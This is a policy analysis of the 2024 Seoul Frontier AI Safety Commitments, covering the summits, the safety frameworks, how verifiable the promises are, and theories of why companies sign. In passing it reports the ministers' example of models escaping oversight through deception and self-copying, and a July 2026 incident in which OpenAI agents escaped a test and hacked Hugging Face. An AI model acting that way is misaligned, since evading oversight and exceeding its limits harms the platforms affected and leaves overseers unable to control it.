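# Government summits and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments: can official recognition secure promises from AI developers?

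## What the companies promised at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises that sixteen companies made about the gravest risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The companies made them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted. Each company promised to publish, by the next summit, in France, a document explaining how it would assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models.

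The Seoul summit, held on 21–22 May 2024, was the second in a series. The first took place on 1–2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries and the European Union issued a joint declaration on AI risk. Before that summit, the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. The third summit, held in Paris on 10–11 February 2025, was the deadline for the companies' promise.

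Neither host had a law on frontier AI to enforce, but both had convening power, meaning a government's ability to bring companies and other governments together and to set the occasion, agenda and deadline. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), a comment published days before Bletchley, predicted that any British influence over AI worldwide would at first rest largely on this power and on setting an example. The hosts could also offer recognition, meaning public acknowledgement that a company is a responsible developer. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) counts such political endorsement among the soft inducements open to a government that cannot command.

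### Frontier AI, severe risks and safety frameworks

The companies define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can do many kinds of task and that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. The full wording is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the official text. Governments used a slightly broader definition at Bletchley. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also includes narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, if it is capable enough to cause harm. A powerful model that only designs proteins could therefore count as frontier AI for the governments but fall outside the companies' promises.

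The companies' definition of a frontier model also changes as the field advances, so a model that led in May 2024 may no longer qualify a year later. A signatory whose best model trails the leaders can argue that it has no frontier model. Most of its promises would then not apply, because every mention of models in the text refers only to frontier ones.

The companies did not define "severe risks". The closest thing to a definition came a day later from the ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union, whose statement appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers gave two examples: a model could give meaningful help to non-state groups trying to make, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, or it could escape human oversight by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving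 people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Their examples do not include cyberattacks, although the Bletchley governments had singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The statement does not bind the companies, so each of them decides for itself which risks are severe.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework. METR, a non-profit research group that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and by the time of the summit Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each adopted a framework. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, describes how the Seoul commitments drew on these three frameworks.

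Most frameworks are based on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments". The company first sets a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which it says it must act. It then tests its models to see whether any has reached that threshold. If one has, the company adds mitigations, measures that lower the risk, such as filtering the model's answers or securing the files that contain the model. If the mitigations fall short, the company holds the model back.

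Two examples from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) show what a threshold looks like. Anthropic set one at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. OpenAI uses two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

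### The sixteen signatories

The official list is in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the press release that announced the commitments. Sorted by the country where each company has its headquarters, it looks like this:

| Home country | Signatories on 21 May 2024 |
|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |
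| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere |
| China | Zhipu.ai |
| France | Mistral AI |

Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit.

Headquarters matter because the companies gave their "home governments" a role in advising on thresholds, evaluating models and receiving information too sensitive to publish. Nine of the sixteen companies have the US government as their home government, and none has the British government. Google DeepMind has its main offices in London, but its parent company is Californian. The British government did much to collect the promises, but it has no home-government role under them and has to rely on companies choosing to treat it as one of the "trusted actors" the text also mentions. Zhipu's case is unusual for a different reason, since China signed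 neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement at Seoul.

The press release praised the commitments more strongly than the Seoul Declaration did. In the release, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said they would ensure transparency and accountability from the world's leading AI companies, and people from thirteen of the sixteen signatories added statements of their own. In the Declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union "note" the companies' commitments. Diplomats choose such verbs carefully, and noting a text means only acknowledging that it exists. In the next paragraph, the leaders "welcome" an agreement among themselves on safety science.

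### Paragraphs I to VIII

The body of the commitments has eight numbered paragraphs under three headings, which the companies call outcomes. Paragraphs I to V cover risk management, paragraph VI covers accountability, and paragraphs VII and VIII cover transparency. An outsider could verify much more of some paragraphs than of others.

In paragraph I, the companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout a model's life. They firmly commit to assessment before release, but to assessment before and during training only "as appropriate". They should also consider results from independent testers and governments "as appropriate". Outsiders can see whether a company publishes a risk assessment when it releases a model, and whether the assessment includes anyone else's test results, but they can't know whether staff ran tests halfway through training unless the company discloses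 it.

Paragraph II, the most specific of the eight, covers thresholds. The companies promise to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation, and to monitor how close their models come to them. They should explain how they arrived at the thresholds and give concrete examples of intolerable situations. They should also take advice from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate", and respect the international agreements that bind those governments. Anyone who reads a company's framework can check whether it includes thresholds, an explanation and examples.

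Judging the thresholds is harder. The companies left themselves free to define them by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, the setting in which the model is used, or other factors. They agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but didn't specify who should be able to do so. A company could arguably meet this condition even if only its own staff could make the assessment. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the result two years on is a fragmented set of thresholds that are often impossible to compare or audit, so a company can justify the pace of its releases while claiming to honour much the same commitments as its competitors.

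In Paragraph III, companies promise to "articulate" how they will identify and implement mitigations. A clear description satisfies this promise, and an outsider can check that one exists, but finding out whether the measures work requires testing the model itself. The companies name two kinds of measure, changing how a system behaves and securing "unreleased model weights". Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The promise covers only unreleased weights because theft is no longer a concern once weights are public, so companies can still give theirs away. Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute both used their statements in the press release to promote open models.

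The strongest promise, the pause commitment, is in paragraph IV. Companies agree to set out the processes they intend to follow when a model's risk reaches a threshold. These include processes to continue developing and deploying the model only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they commit not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below it.

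Suppose a company sets its threshold at meaningful help to novices in making a pathogen, and its testers find that a new model gives such help. The company trains the model to refuse, adds a filter, tests again and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable. It may then release the model without breaking its promise. If no filter works well enough, it has to stop. But the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests, estimates the risk and makes the decision, while the public sees only whether the model is released. Outsiders can check whether a framework contains a stopping rule, but they would need the test results to check whether the company obeyed it. If the company never declares that a model has crossed the threshold, it also doesn't have to show that it would stop.

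The promise covers development as well as release, though British ministers did not always make this clear. When the summit closed, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, described the aim for companies as setting thresholds beyond which "they won't release their models", in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Covering development matters because an unreleased model can still do damage if someone steals it or if it escapes its developer's control.

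Paragraph V, on continued investment, gives an outsider almost nothing to check. The companies promise to "continually invest" in their ability to meet the commitments above, but they specify no amount or baseline. They also promise to contribute to emerging standards and take them into account, which a company could show by taking part in standards work.

In paragraph VI, the companies promise to adhere to paragraphs I to V, partly by assigning people, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to the job. Readers can see whether a framework names the executive or committee that decides on releases, but not whether that committee has ever refused a release or how many staff it has.

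In paragraph VII the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the first six. They may withhold information that would increase risk, such as details that would help someone misuse a model, and sensitive commercial information if the harm of disclosing it would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company applies that second test itself and need not publish its reasoning. It should still share the details privately with trusted actors, again "as appropriate". Outsiders can see what a company has published, but they can't tell whether it left something out to protect a secret or because it never did the work.

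Paragraph VIII is the easiest to satisfy. It commits companies to explaining "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company that involves none of them can comply by saying so. Still, anyone can look for the explanation, and a statement that no outsider had checked the company's adherence would be informative.

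The companies also list what they call current best practices before the numbered paragraphs. Among other things, they affirm that they will have people attack their models to find weaknesses, reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The list sets no dates for any of these practices. Outsiders can see whether a company has adopted some of them, such as a bounty programme, but others, such as helping to address the world's greatest challenges, are so broad that any company could claim to have met them.

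### The one promise with a date

The commitments described so far are continuing duties. The only deadline is in the opening paragraph, where the companies promise to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the summit in France. An outsider could check that on 10 February 2025 by looking at each company's website. According to the press release, companies had to publish a framework "where they have not done so already", so a company with one in place did not need to write another.

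The sentence that sets the deadline does not list what a framework must contain, so the number of companies that met the deadline depends on how the commitment is read. On a lenient reading, any published document that deals with severe risks counts. A stricter reading follows from paragraph VIII, where the companies refer to their safety framework "as described under I-VI". A framework without thresholds, or without a process for setting them, would then not yet fulfil the promise, even if it was published on time. The stricter reading seems better, since a framework without thresholds would leave out the core of the agreement.

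A second difficulty is that a framework is mostly a plan. The companies promised to develop and deploy their models responsibly, in line with the commitments, and to demonstrate how they had achieved this by publishing the framework. But a framework can show what a company intends to do when a model turns out to be dangerous, not what it did with its last one. It may also be hard to hold a company to the plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve published frameworks and found the wording vague enough that readers would struggle to determine whether a company had kept its commitments.

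### Changes, monitoring and penalties

The companies also reserved the right to change the approaches "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" as the science develops. They said they would announce any changes publicly and give their reasons. This flexibility is defensible because methods for testing AI models were still immature in 2024, and a company bound to that year's tests would soon have been measuring the wrong things.

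However, the clause covers all eight paragraphs, including the commitment to pause, and leaves only the three broad outcomes fixed. A company could raise a threshold that its next model was about to cross, publish an explanation, and claim to have complied with the text. One could argue that a company that drops the promise to stop has abandoned one of the outcomes, effective management of risk, and not just revised its approach, but the wording does not settle this. The duty to give reasons is at least easy to check, because anyone who keeps the old version of a framework can compare it with the new one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of several kinds of AI governance, rates companies' voluntary commitments, including those from Seoul, as failing on accountability, and notes that companies revise them unilaterally.

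The text provides for no monitor, penalty or review. It assigns nobody to receive or grade the frameworks, and it gives no date later than the Paris summit. The British government lists the document under "Guidance" on its website.

Regular summits may have made up for some of this. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the regular meetings kept participants accountable. They cite Seoul, where states got companies to promise frameworks in time for Paris. Their memo drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, who had some reason to view them favourably, and it appeared before the results of Paris were known. Their argument is still plausible, because a company that arrives without a framework risks embarrassment in front of governments and rivals. But the commitments do not require the host of the next summit to ask which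 companies have delivered.

On the day of the announcement, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the scientific report prepared for the summits, welcomed the commitments in the government's press release and added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that when the publication asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

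In July 2025, a member of parliament similarly asked what the government was doing to make sure that the signatories kept their word. Feryal Clark, then a junior technology minister, replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the state body that tests advanced models, was talking with the major developers about their frameworks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Clark mentioned no consequence for a company that fell short.

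The question came up again after OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI on 4 September. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked whether the government still believed that voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering additional legal requirements.

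## How the Bletchley and Seoul summits obtained the signatures

The British government first sought promises from AI developers a year before Seoul. In May 2023, Rishi Sunak received the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which draws on people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that Sunak turned the conversation from economic opportunity to risk. He invited the three to a summit Britain was planning for November and got each to agree to let officials test new models before release. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the three executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Both accounts can be true, but if the second is right, the companies helped bring about the summit where governments asked them for promises.

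About three weeks later, Sunak announced at a London technology conference that the companies had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models. Officials had negotiated that phrase with the companies, but not what the access would include. They then asked for the models' weights. The companies refused, partly because handing weights to one government would make it harder to refuse others. Officials soon found that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

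The companies did give way on a smaller matter, agreeing not to keep logs of the government's tests on their servers or make individual testers identify themselves. TIME reports that officials came to think it far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them, because all the testing depended on their cooperation. The government got only what the companies were willing to give in this negotiation, which is the best-documented one in the whole episode.

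### The request of September 2023

In September 2023, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. The government asked seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) about nine areas:

- responsible capability scaling, meaning rules fixed in advance for handling more dangerous models
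- testing models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses
- sharing information about models with governments and users
- security, including the protection of weights
- ways for outsiders to report flaws
- labels for AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI
- preventing and monitoring misuse
- checks on training data

Many leading developers had already made commitments in six of the nine areas in July 2023, so answering the request mostly meant describing how they were keeping those promises. The three new areas were capability scaling, misuse and training data.

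The answers appeared on 27 October, five days before the summit. The UK government's notice that day, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, lists six companies as publishing and leaves out Inflection. But the page that collects the answers, part of the government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), links to seven policies, including Inflection's. The notice probably leaves out Inflection because it was a late addition to the list, as *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* describes it. That commentary is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

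All seven companies therefore answered, but the request set no minimum standard. A company could answer that it was still working on a policy, as Google DeepMind did on capability scaling.

### The companion paper and the scores

On the same day, the government published the main paper in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, its own account of good practice in the nine areas. The government called the paper a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and said it was not government policy. The most ambitious part, on responsible capability scaling, resembles an early draft of what companies later signed at Seoul. A developer would assess a model's risks before building and releasing it, set risk thresholds in advance, and commit to particular mitigations at each threshold. It would then assess the remaining risk and prepare to pause if the agreed mitigations were not in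 place.

The paper is also more specific than the Seoul text about how to make such a system work. It recommends defining thresholds by specific, testable observations, so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. Because tests are unreliable, it suggests lower "buffer" thresholds that trigger action before a model reaches the dangerous level. It proposes that developers tell the relevant government authorities when a model reaches a threshold, and again before release, after adding mitigations and reassessing the risk. It also lists independent audits as one way to check a developer's work.

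Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and 13 colleagues then compared the answers of the six companies in the government's notice with this paper. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, they counted 42 practices in the paper. For each practice, a company received 2 points if its policy met it, 1 if it perhaps did and 0 if it did not, for a maximum of 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked every score.

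| Company | Score | Main reason for lost points, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Seems to have taken questions about training data to be about users' data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Still preparing its policy on capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy on capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | Had not yet published that policy |
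| Amazon | 58% | Offered little on reporting, and no commitment to outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | Weak on securing weights and on monitoring misuse, given its support for open models |

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues write that no company met more than 82% of the practices, but their scoring gave half marks for a "perhaps". A company could have scored 82% by clearly meeting 27 of the 42 practices and perhaps meeting the other 15. The scoring also weighted every practice equally, so preparing to pause counted no more than promising to do safety research, which all six companies did. A low score may also partly reflect a brief answer to a broad question, because the government published its detailed list on the same day as the companies' answers, although it had consulted companies while writing the list.

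The order of the companies is probably more reliable than the scores. Nate Soares and Matthew Gray, who read the policies for MIRI, also put Anthropic and OpenAI at or near the top and Meta last. They judged by much harsher standards, though, and Soares found none of the policies close to adequate. Gray doubted how much anyone could learn from the documents. He asked, for example, whether it mattered that one company offered up to $15,000 for reports of flaws and another up to $20,000.

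The government had said in its notice that several companies were already putting capability scaling into action, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues found in their review that only Anthropic had published a policy on it. Publishing such policies became the central demand at Seoul.

### Bletchley's promise of access

On the second day of the Bletchley summit, leaders of ten countries and the European Union held a session on safety testing with executives from the main developers. China had endorsed the summit's declaration but did not take part in this session. The session produced *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement that the UK government issued as chair and that nobody signed. It lists ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, and records that they and the governments "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. Governments would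 build their capacity for testing, and tests should take place both before and after release. But the statement does not commit any company to hand over a particular model, or to do so by a particular date.

British officials nevertheless treated the session as having produced an agreement. Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute, referred to "the testing agreement at Bletchley" in its *Fourth progress report*, published just before the Seoul summit.

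In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to give AISI access before release had not yet done so. When Computer Weekly asked the technology department about this during the Seoul summit, the department praised the new commitments and did not mention access.

Hogarth's report is more favourable but doesn't contradict Politico's count. It describes "real engagement" from the leading companies but mentions only one frontier model, unnamed, that AISI had tested before release. That model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, because three people later told TIME that AISI had tested it in advance. The other two models that TIME names as early tests, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were released after Seoul.

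It is hard to say whether the three companies had broken a promise. The prime minister announced the Downing Street agreement as a commitment, but only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had made it, so at least one of the four developers that Politico counted was not part of it. The published wording, in June as at Bletchley, was so loose that a company could deny having promised AISI access to any specific model. The British government is partly to blame because it announced the Downing Street promise before working out what the promise meant. Access did improve, and by January 2025 at least three frontier models had been tested before their public launch, but outsiders learned of this from company documents and unnamed insiders.

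### What changed at Seoul

At Bletchley, each company wrote its own answer under the government's headings. At Seoul, the companies all accepted one text, the governments published the companies' names, and the promised safety frameworks were due by the next summit. These changes made a broken promise much easier to see than in April 2024, when no outsider could tell which models AISI had received.

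The governments also asked for less in one respect, because the new text contains no promise to give AISI a model before release. Instead of access, which they had to negotiate with each company, they now requested a public document.

The Seoul signatories were also a wider group. Nine of the sixteen had already appeared in the Bletchley statement on testing. The other seven were Cohere, G42, IBM, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, five of which are from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates or China. South Korea's role as co-host presumably helped with Naver and Samsung, but the official documents do not describe how either government recruited anyone. Zhipu's signature is the most puzzling, because Chinese officials and leading Chinese companies attended the summit, but the documents do not explain why this one Chinese company signed or whether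 Beijing encouraged it.

The published accounts also don't make clear who drafted the text. The UK government said in its press release that Britain and South Korea had "secured" the commitments. *Our First Year*, a review of AISI's work by Ilott and Leung, its director and chief technology officer, used the same verb. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, gave the companies a larger part, saying in his statement for the release that they had "established" the commitments in collaboration with the two governments.

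The wording of the Seoul commitments suggests that the drafters worked from the British paper of October 2023. Both texts define frontier AI in almost the same way, and the Seoul sequence of thresholds, mitigations, remaining risk and pause follows the paper's section on capability scaling. British officials are therefore the most likely to have written a first draft. But they had taken much of their material from the companies. The paper was meant to describe practices that some developers already followed, and the Seoul text also drew on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The governments were asking at least those three companies to promise publicly to do something the companies had already begun.

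The companies almost certainly agreed before the summit opened, although Lee spoke of commitments made "during" it. The British release carried prepared statements from most of the signatories on the first day, and large companies rarely approve such statements within hours. The format also left little opportunity for last-minute bargaining with heads of government. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a "mini summit" held partly online, and the leaders' session was virtual. The official documents don't give the date on which any company agreed.

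Nor do they say what the two sides bargained over. The nearest thing to evidence is a comparison between the British paper and the text that companies signed:

| Subject | British paper, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a threshold | Observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it | It should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed it |
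| Telling governments | When a model reaches a threshold, and again before release | More detailed information to trusted actors, "as appropriate" |
| Outside checks | External verification, such as independent audits | An explanation of "how, if at all," outsiders take part |

In each row the later text is weaker. Companies may have objected to the stronger versions. Or officials may never have proposed them, either because they wanted one text that sixteen very different companies could accept or because they thought it unwise to turn optional suggestions into promises. Without earlier drafts or an account from a negotiator, nobody outside the talks can tell which explanation is correct.

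In the press release, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, said the company was "particularly glad" that the commitments stressed refining approaches as the science develops. Her remark suggests that OpenAI valued the part of the agreement that lets companies revise their frameworks, though it doesn't show that OpenAI asked for it.

The official documents also do not list which companies, besides the signatories, the governments approached. This gap matters more for judging the governments' influence. Sixteen signatures from sixteen requests would be strong evidence of convening power, much stronger than sixteen from forty. All seven companies that received the Bletchley request complied, but they only had to describe what they were doing.

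### Help with writing the frameworks

Most of the sixteen companies left Seoul without a framework, and the governments had not settled what a framework should include about thresholds. On 22 May the ministers at Seoul set a goal of working with companies and researchers to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risks before the French summit. Companies therefore had to set their own thresholds while governments were still developing these proposals.

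Britain's main public offer of help came in the autumn, after the Labour Party had replaced Sunak's government. The UK government's press release *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* (19 September 2024) announced a conference in San Francisco on 21–22 November, less than three months before the deadline. AISI organised it with the Centre for the Governance of AI, the research group behind *From Turing to Tomorrow*.

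The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its call for submissions in *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*. It invited about 100 people from the signatories and research organisations, and told companies they could present finished or draft frameworks, or parts of them, for comment. Its questions followed the numbered commitments. On thresholds, for example, it asked how companies define them, how anyone could check that they are adequate, and who should set them. It also asked what difficulties companies faced if they had not yet produced a framework, and what resources would help them.

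The conference let companies present their work to specialists in private before they had to publish it. It also set an intermediate date by which having nothing to show would be awkward. But AISI did not require a draft from anyone in its call, and the government did not say in its announcement which signatories would attend. AISI planned to publish most of the submissions.

AISI may also have helped individual companies in private. It says that its close work with developers lets it "support their safety-related decisions", but doesn't say whether that included drafting a framework. In *Our First Year*, published shortly before the conference, Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI was working with industry and others to flesh out specific thresholds. They also wrote that AISI's tests were not government safety certificates and that it never endorsed a model as safe. A company that cooperated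 could therefore expect advice, but not official approval of its products.

Companies could get more practical guidance from outside government. METR published a comparison of the three detailed frameworks that then existed, with excerpts that a newcomer could copy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, published an *Issue Brief* that set out five components of a framework and matched them to the paragraphs of the Seoul commitments. The components were identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models, mitigating risks and governing the whole process.

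The Forum's advice differed from the ministers' statement on which risks to cover. The Forum told companies to analyse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, but treated increasingly autonomous systems as a risk that lacked broad consensus and might be added later. The ministers' two examples had included escape from human oversight but not cyberattacks. A signatory could therefore follow the Forum's advice and produce a respectable framework that omitted one of the two risks the ministers had singled out.

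The fullest guide to writing an effective framework was *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a 38-page summary of what companies, governments and researchers had learned. Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson (2025) submitted it on 5 February, five days before the Paris summit opened, which was too late for it to be of much use for the deadline.

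## The case that government recognition can buy commitments

The hosts at Seoul could offer companies little except recognition: public praise, a place on an official list and a seat at the next summit. One explanation for the sixteen signatures is that companies valued this recognition enough to make promises in return. A more hopeful version is that they would also keep those promises to avoid losing it.

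The ministers who announced the commitments spoke of creating a norm. In the UK government's press release, Sunak said the agreement "sets a precedent for global standards on AI safety", and Lee, the South Korean minister, was confident that it would become best practice across the industry. Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel, said it showed "the value of focused international Safety Summits". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, came closest to explaining how praise could lead to action. He expected the commitments to help the public "judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety", and a company has something to lose if the public can tell that it falls short.

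The Guardian's *TechScape* (2024) offers a more detached version of the argument than a government announcement would. Its columnist, who attended the summit, conceded that the agreements were toothless and that officials had largely settled them before anyone arrived, but still counted the summit a success because "a hard deadline and a stage from which to announce success" had given everyone a motive to sign.

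### What recognition is worth to a company

Sociologists who study organisations would say the companies stood to gain legitimacy. In *Managing Legitimacy*, Suchman (1995) defined this as a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the standards of the society around it. Suchman distinguished three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, as when a bank buys from an AI company because it expects fewer problems. Moral legitimacy rests on approval, as when a researcher joins the company because it seems to behave well. Cognitive legitimacy rests on being taken for granted, as when officials invite the same few developers to every meeting without questioning the choice.

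In their review *Organizational Legitimacy*, Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), including Suchman, dropped the word "desirable" from the definition of legitimacy because an organisation can be acceptable without being liked. They sort organisations into four groups: those accepted without thought, those examined and found proper, those under debate, and those society rejects. Frontier AI developers arguably belonged to the third group in 2024, since 28 countries had just signed a declaration about the risks of their products. According to the review, organisations under debate have less freedom and are monitored more closely. Official recognition could therefore be valuable to a developer if it moved the company from "debated" to "proper", even if nobody admired the company as a result.

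The most direct benefit of recognition is access to customers. Deephouse and colleagues describe how the Canadian province of British Columbia decided to give timber contracts only to firms that could show that they and their subcontractors had acceptable safety standards. No government at Seoul promised to buy only from signatories, but a hospital or ministry choosing between two models might prefer the one from a company on an official list, partly because the choice would be easier to defend if something went wrong. Investors may also see a recognised company as less likely to run into trouble with the state. Recognition could help recruitment more in AI than in most industries, because many of the researchers developers compete to hire worry about the technology's risks, though it is hard to say how many would notice a government's list.

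There is better evidence that joining a voluntary programme can improve how officials treat a company. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of voluntary environmental programmes, describes the 33/50 programme, which the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to join by letter. The EPA promised no favours in return, but inspection rates fell by 6.6% for companies that joined and rose by 8% for those that did not. Cleaner companies may have been more likely to join and less in need of inspection, so the programme itself may not explain the whole gap.

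AI developers had no comparable inspections to avoid in 2024. For them, better treatment would more likely mean meetings with ministers and a chance to be heard when officials write later rules. David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, said the Seoul commitments were in many ways "the culmination of a multi-year effort to establish global norms". A company that helps establish norms can try to keep them close to its existing practices.

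However, governments cannot simply give a company legitimacy. Deephouse and colleagues quote the sociologist W. Richard Scott, who wrote that legitimacy is "not a commodity to be possessed or exchanged". The media, the public, investors and campaigners form their own judgements, and a minister's praise does little for a company if they all ignore it.

### A club with a shared reputation

Potoski and Prakash explain voluntary programmes with the economic theory of clubs. A club good is something members can share without using it up but outsiders cannot have, such as an uncrowded golf course. In a voluntary programme, the club good is the reputation that comes with the programme's name. One company's use of the name does not stop another from using it, but only members may use it. Members' main obligation is to do what the programme requires, not to pay fees.

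The Seoul list fits this description fairly well. Google and Naver could both call themselves signatories, while a company that refused could not. Potoski and Prakash also find that such a signal is worth more to firms with few other ways to show good conduct. That would make the list more valuable to G42 or the Technology Innovation Institute, both from the United Arab Emirates, than to Anthropic, which had built its public image around safety. In the press release, a G42 executive said the company was "proud to join this coalition".

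The theory also explains why a company might sign without expecting any reward. Potoski and Prakash note that the people whose opinion matters to a firm may punish it for staying out of a programme without rewarding it for joining. A well-known developer missing from the Seoul list would have had to explain its absence to journalists and officials, particularly once its rivals had signed. Each new signature makes absence more awkward, but it also makes membership less distinctive, and the list cannot identify the leaders if every company is on it.

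Clubs also face what Potoski and Prakash call shirking, in which a firm joins, enjoys the reputation and ignores the rules. They list three remedies, which they call "swords": outside audits, disclosure of information, and sanctions. The Seoul commitments include some disclosure but require neither audits nor sanctions.

Results from environmental clubs are mixed. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski (2006) report that members of ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that requires outside audits for certification, pollute less on average and comply better with regulations. In their later review, they call the improvement modest and report that studies found no discernible effect from two other programmes, the US chemical industry's Responsible Care and the ski industry's Sustainable Slopes.

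Voluntary programmes run by governments may be weaker still. Coglianese and Nash argue in *Government Clubs* that political constraints prevent the EPA from offering companies much, and predict low participation in all but its most inconsequential programmes. If the same applies to AI, a long list of signatories could mean that the promises were undemanding. Those who think recognition can secure commitments have to argue that recognition at a summit is worth more than a letter from an agency.

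### What a summit adds

A summit gives companies a deadline for deciding whether to make a promise. Without a deadline, a company can consider a promise indefinitely and never have to refuse. The participants at Bletchley planned to hold further summits every six months, according to CSIS, so each summit could serve as the deadline for keeping promises made at the previous one. Paris could still serve that purpose, although it came almost nine months after Seoul.

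Recognition depends on an audience, and the two corporate promises made at the Seoul summit received very different amounts of publicity, depending on which host promoted them and to whom. South Korea treated the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which 14 companies signed, as a significant achievement. The British government instead promoted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with a statement from the prime minister and an offer of interviews with the technology secretary. The Guardian's columnist noted that the English-language press all but ignored the Business Pledge.

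A summit can also reassure companies about their rivals. A developer might be willing to spend time and money on safety if its competitors did the same, but not if it expected to fall behind. Sunak stressed that many leading companies were "all agreeing to the same commitments". The reassurance is incomplete because a company can see that its rivals have signed, but not whether they will comply.

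Political scientists call this kind of steering orchestration. In *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2009) argued that voluntary standards for business were multiplying because treaties had failed to regulate companies adequately, and that states and international organisations should do much more to guide those standards. In a later account by Abbott and colleagues, a government looks for organisations that already share its goal, supports them with resources, guidance or endorsement, and attaches conditions that move them closer to what it wants. Weak governments often have little alternative, and democratic ones may prefer orchestration because it gives opponents fewer chances to block them.

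Much of this matches how the hosts built the Seoul text on the frameworks of three sympathetic developers. But Abbott and colleagues mean a third party between the government and those whose behaviour it wants to change. At Seoul, the companies filled both roles, since they were to write the rules and follow them.

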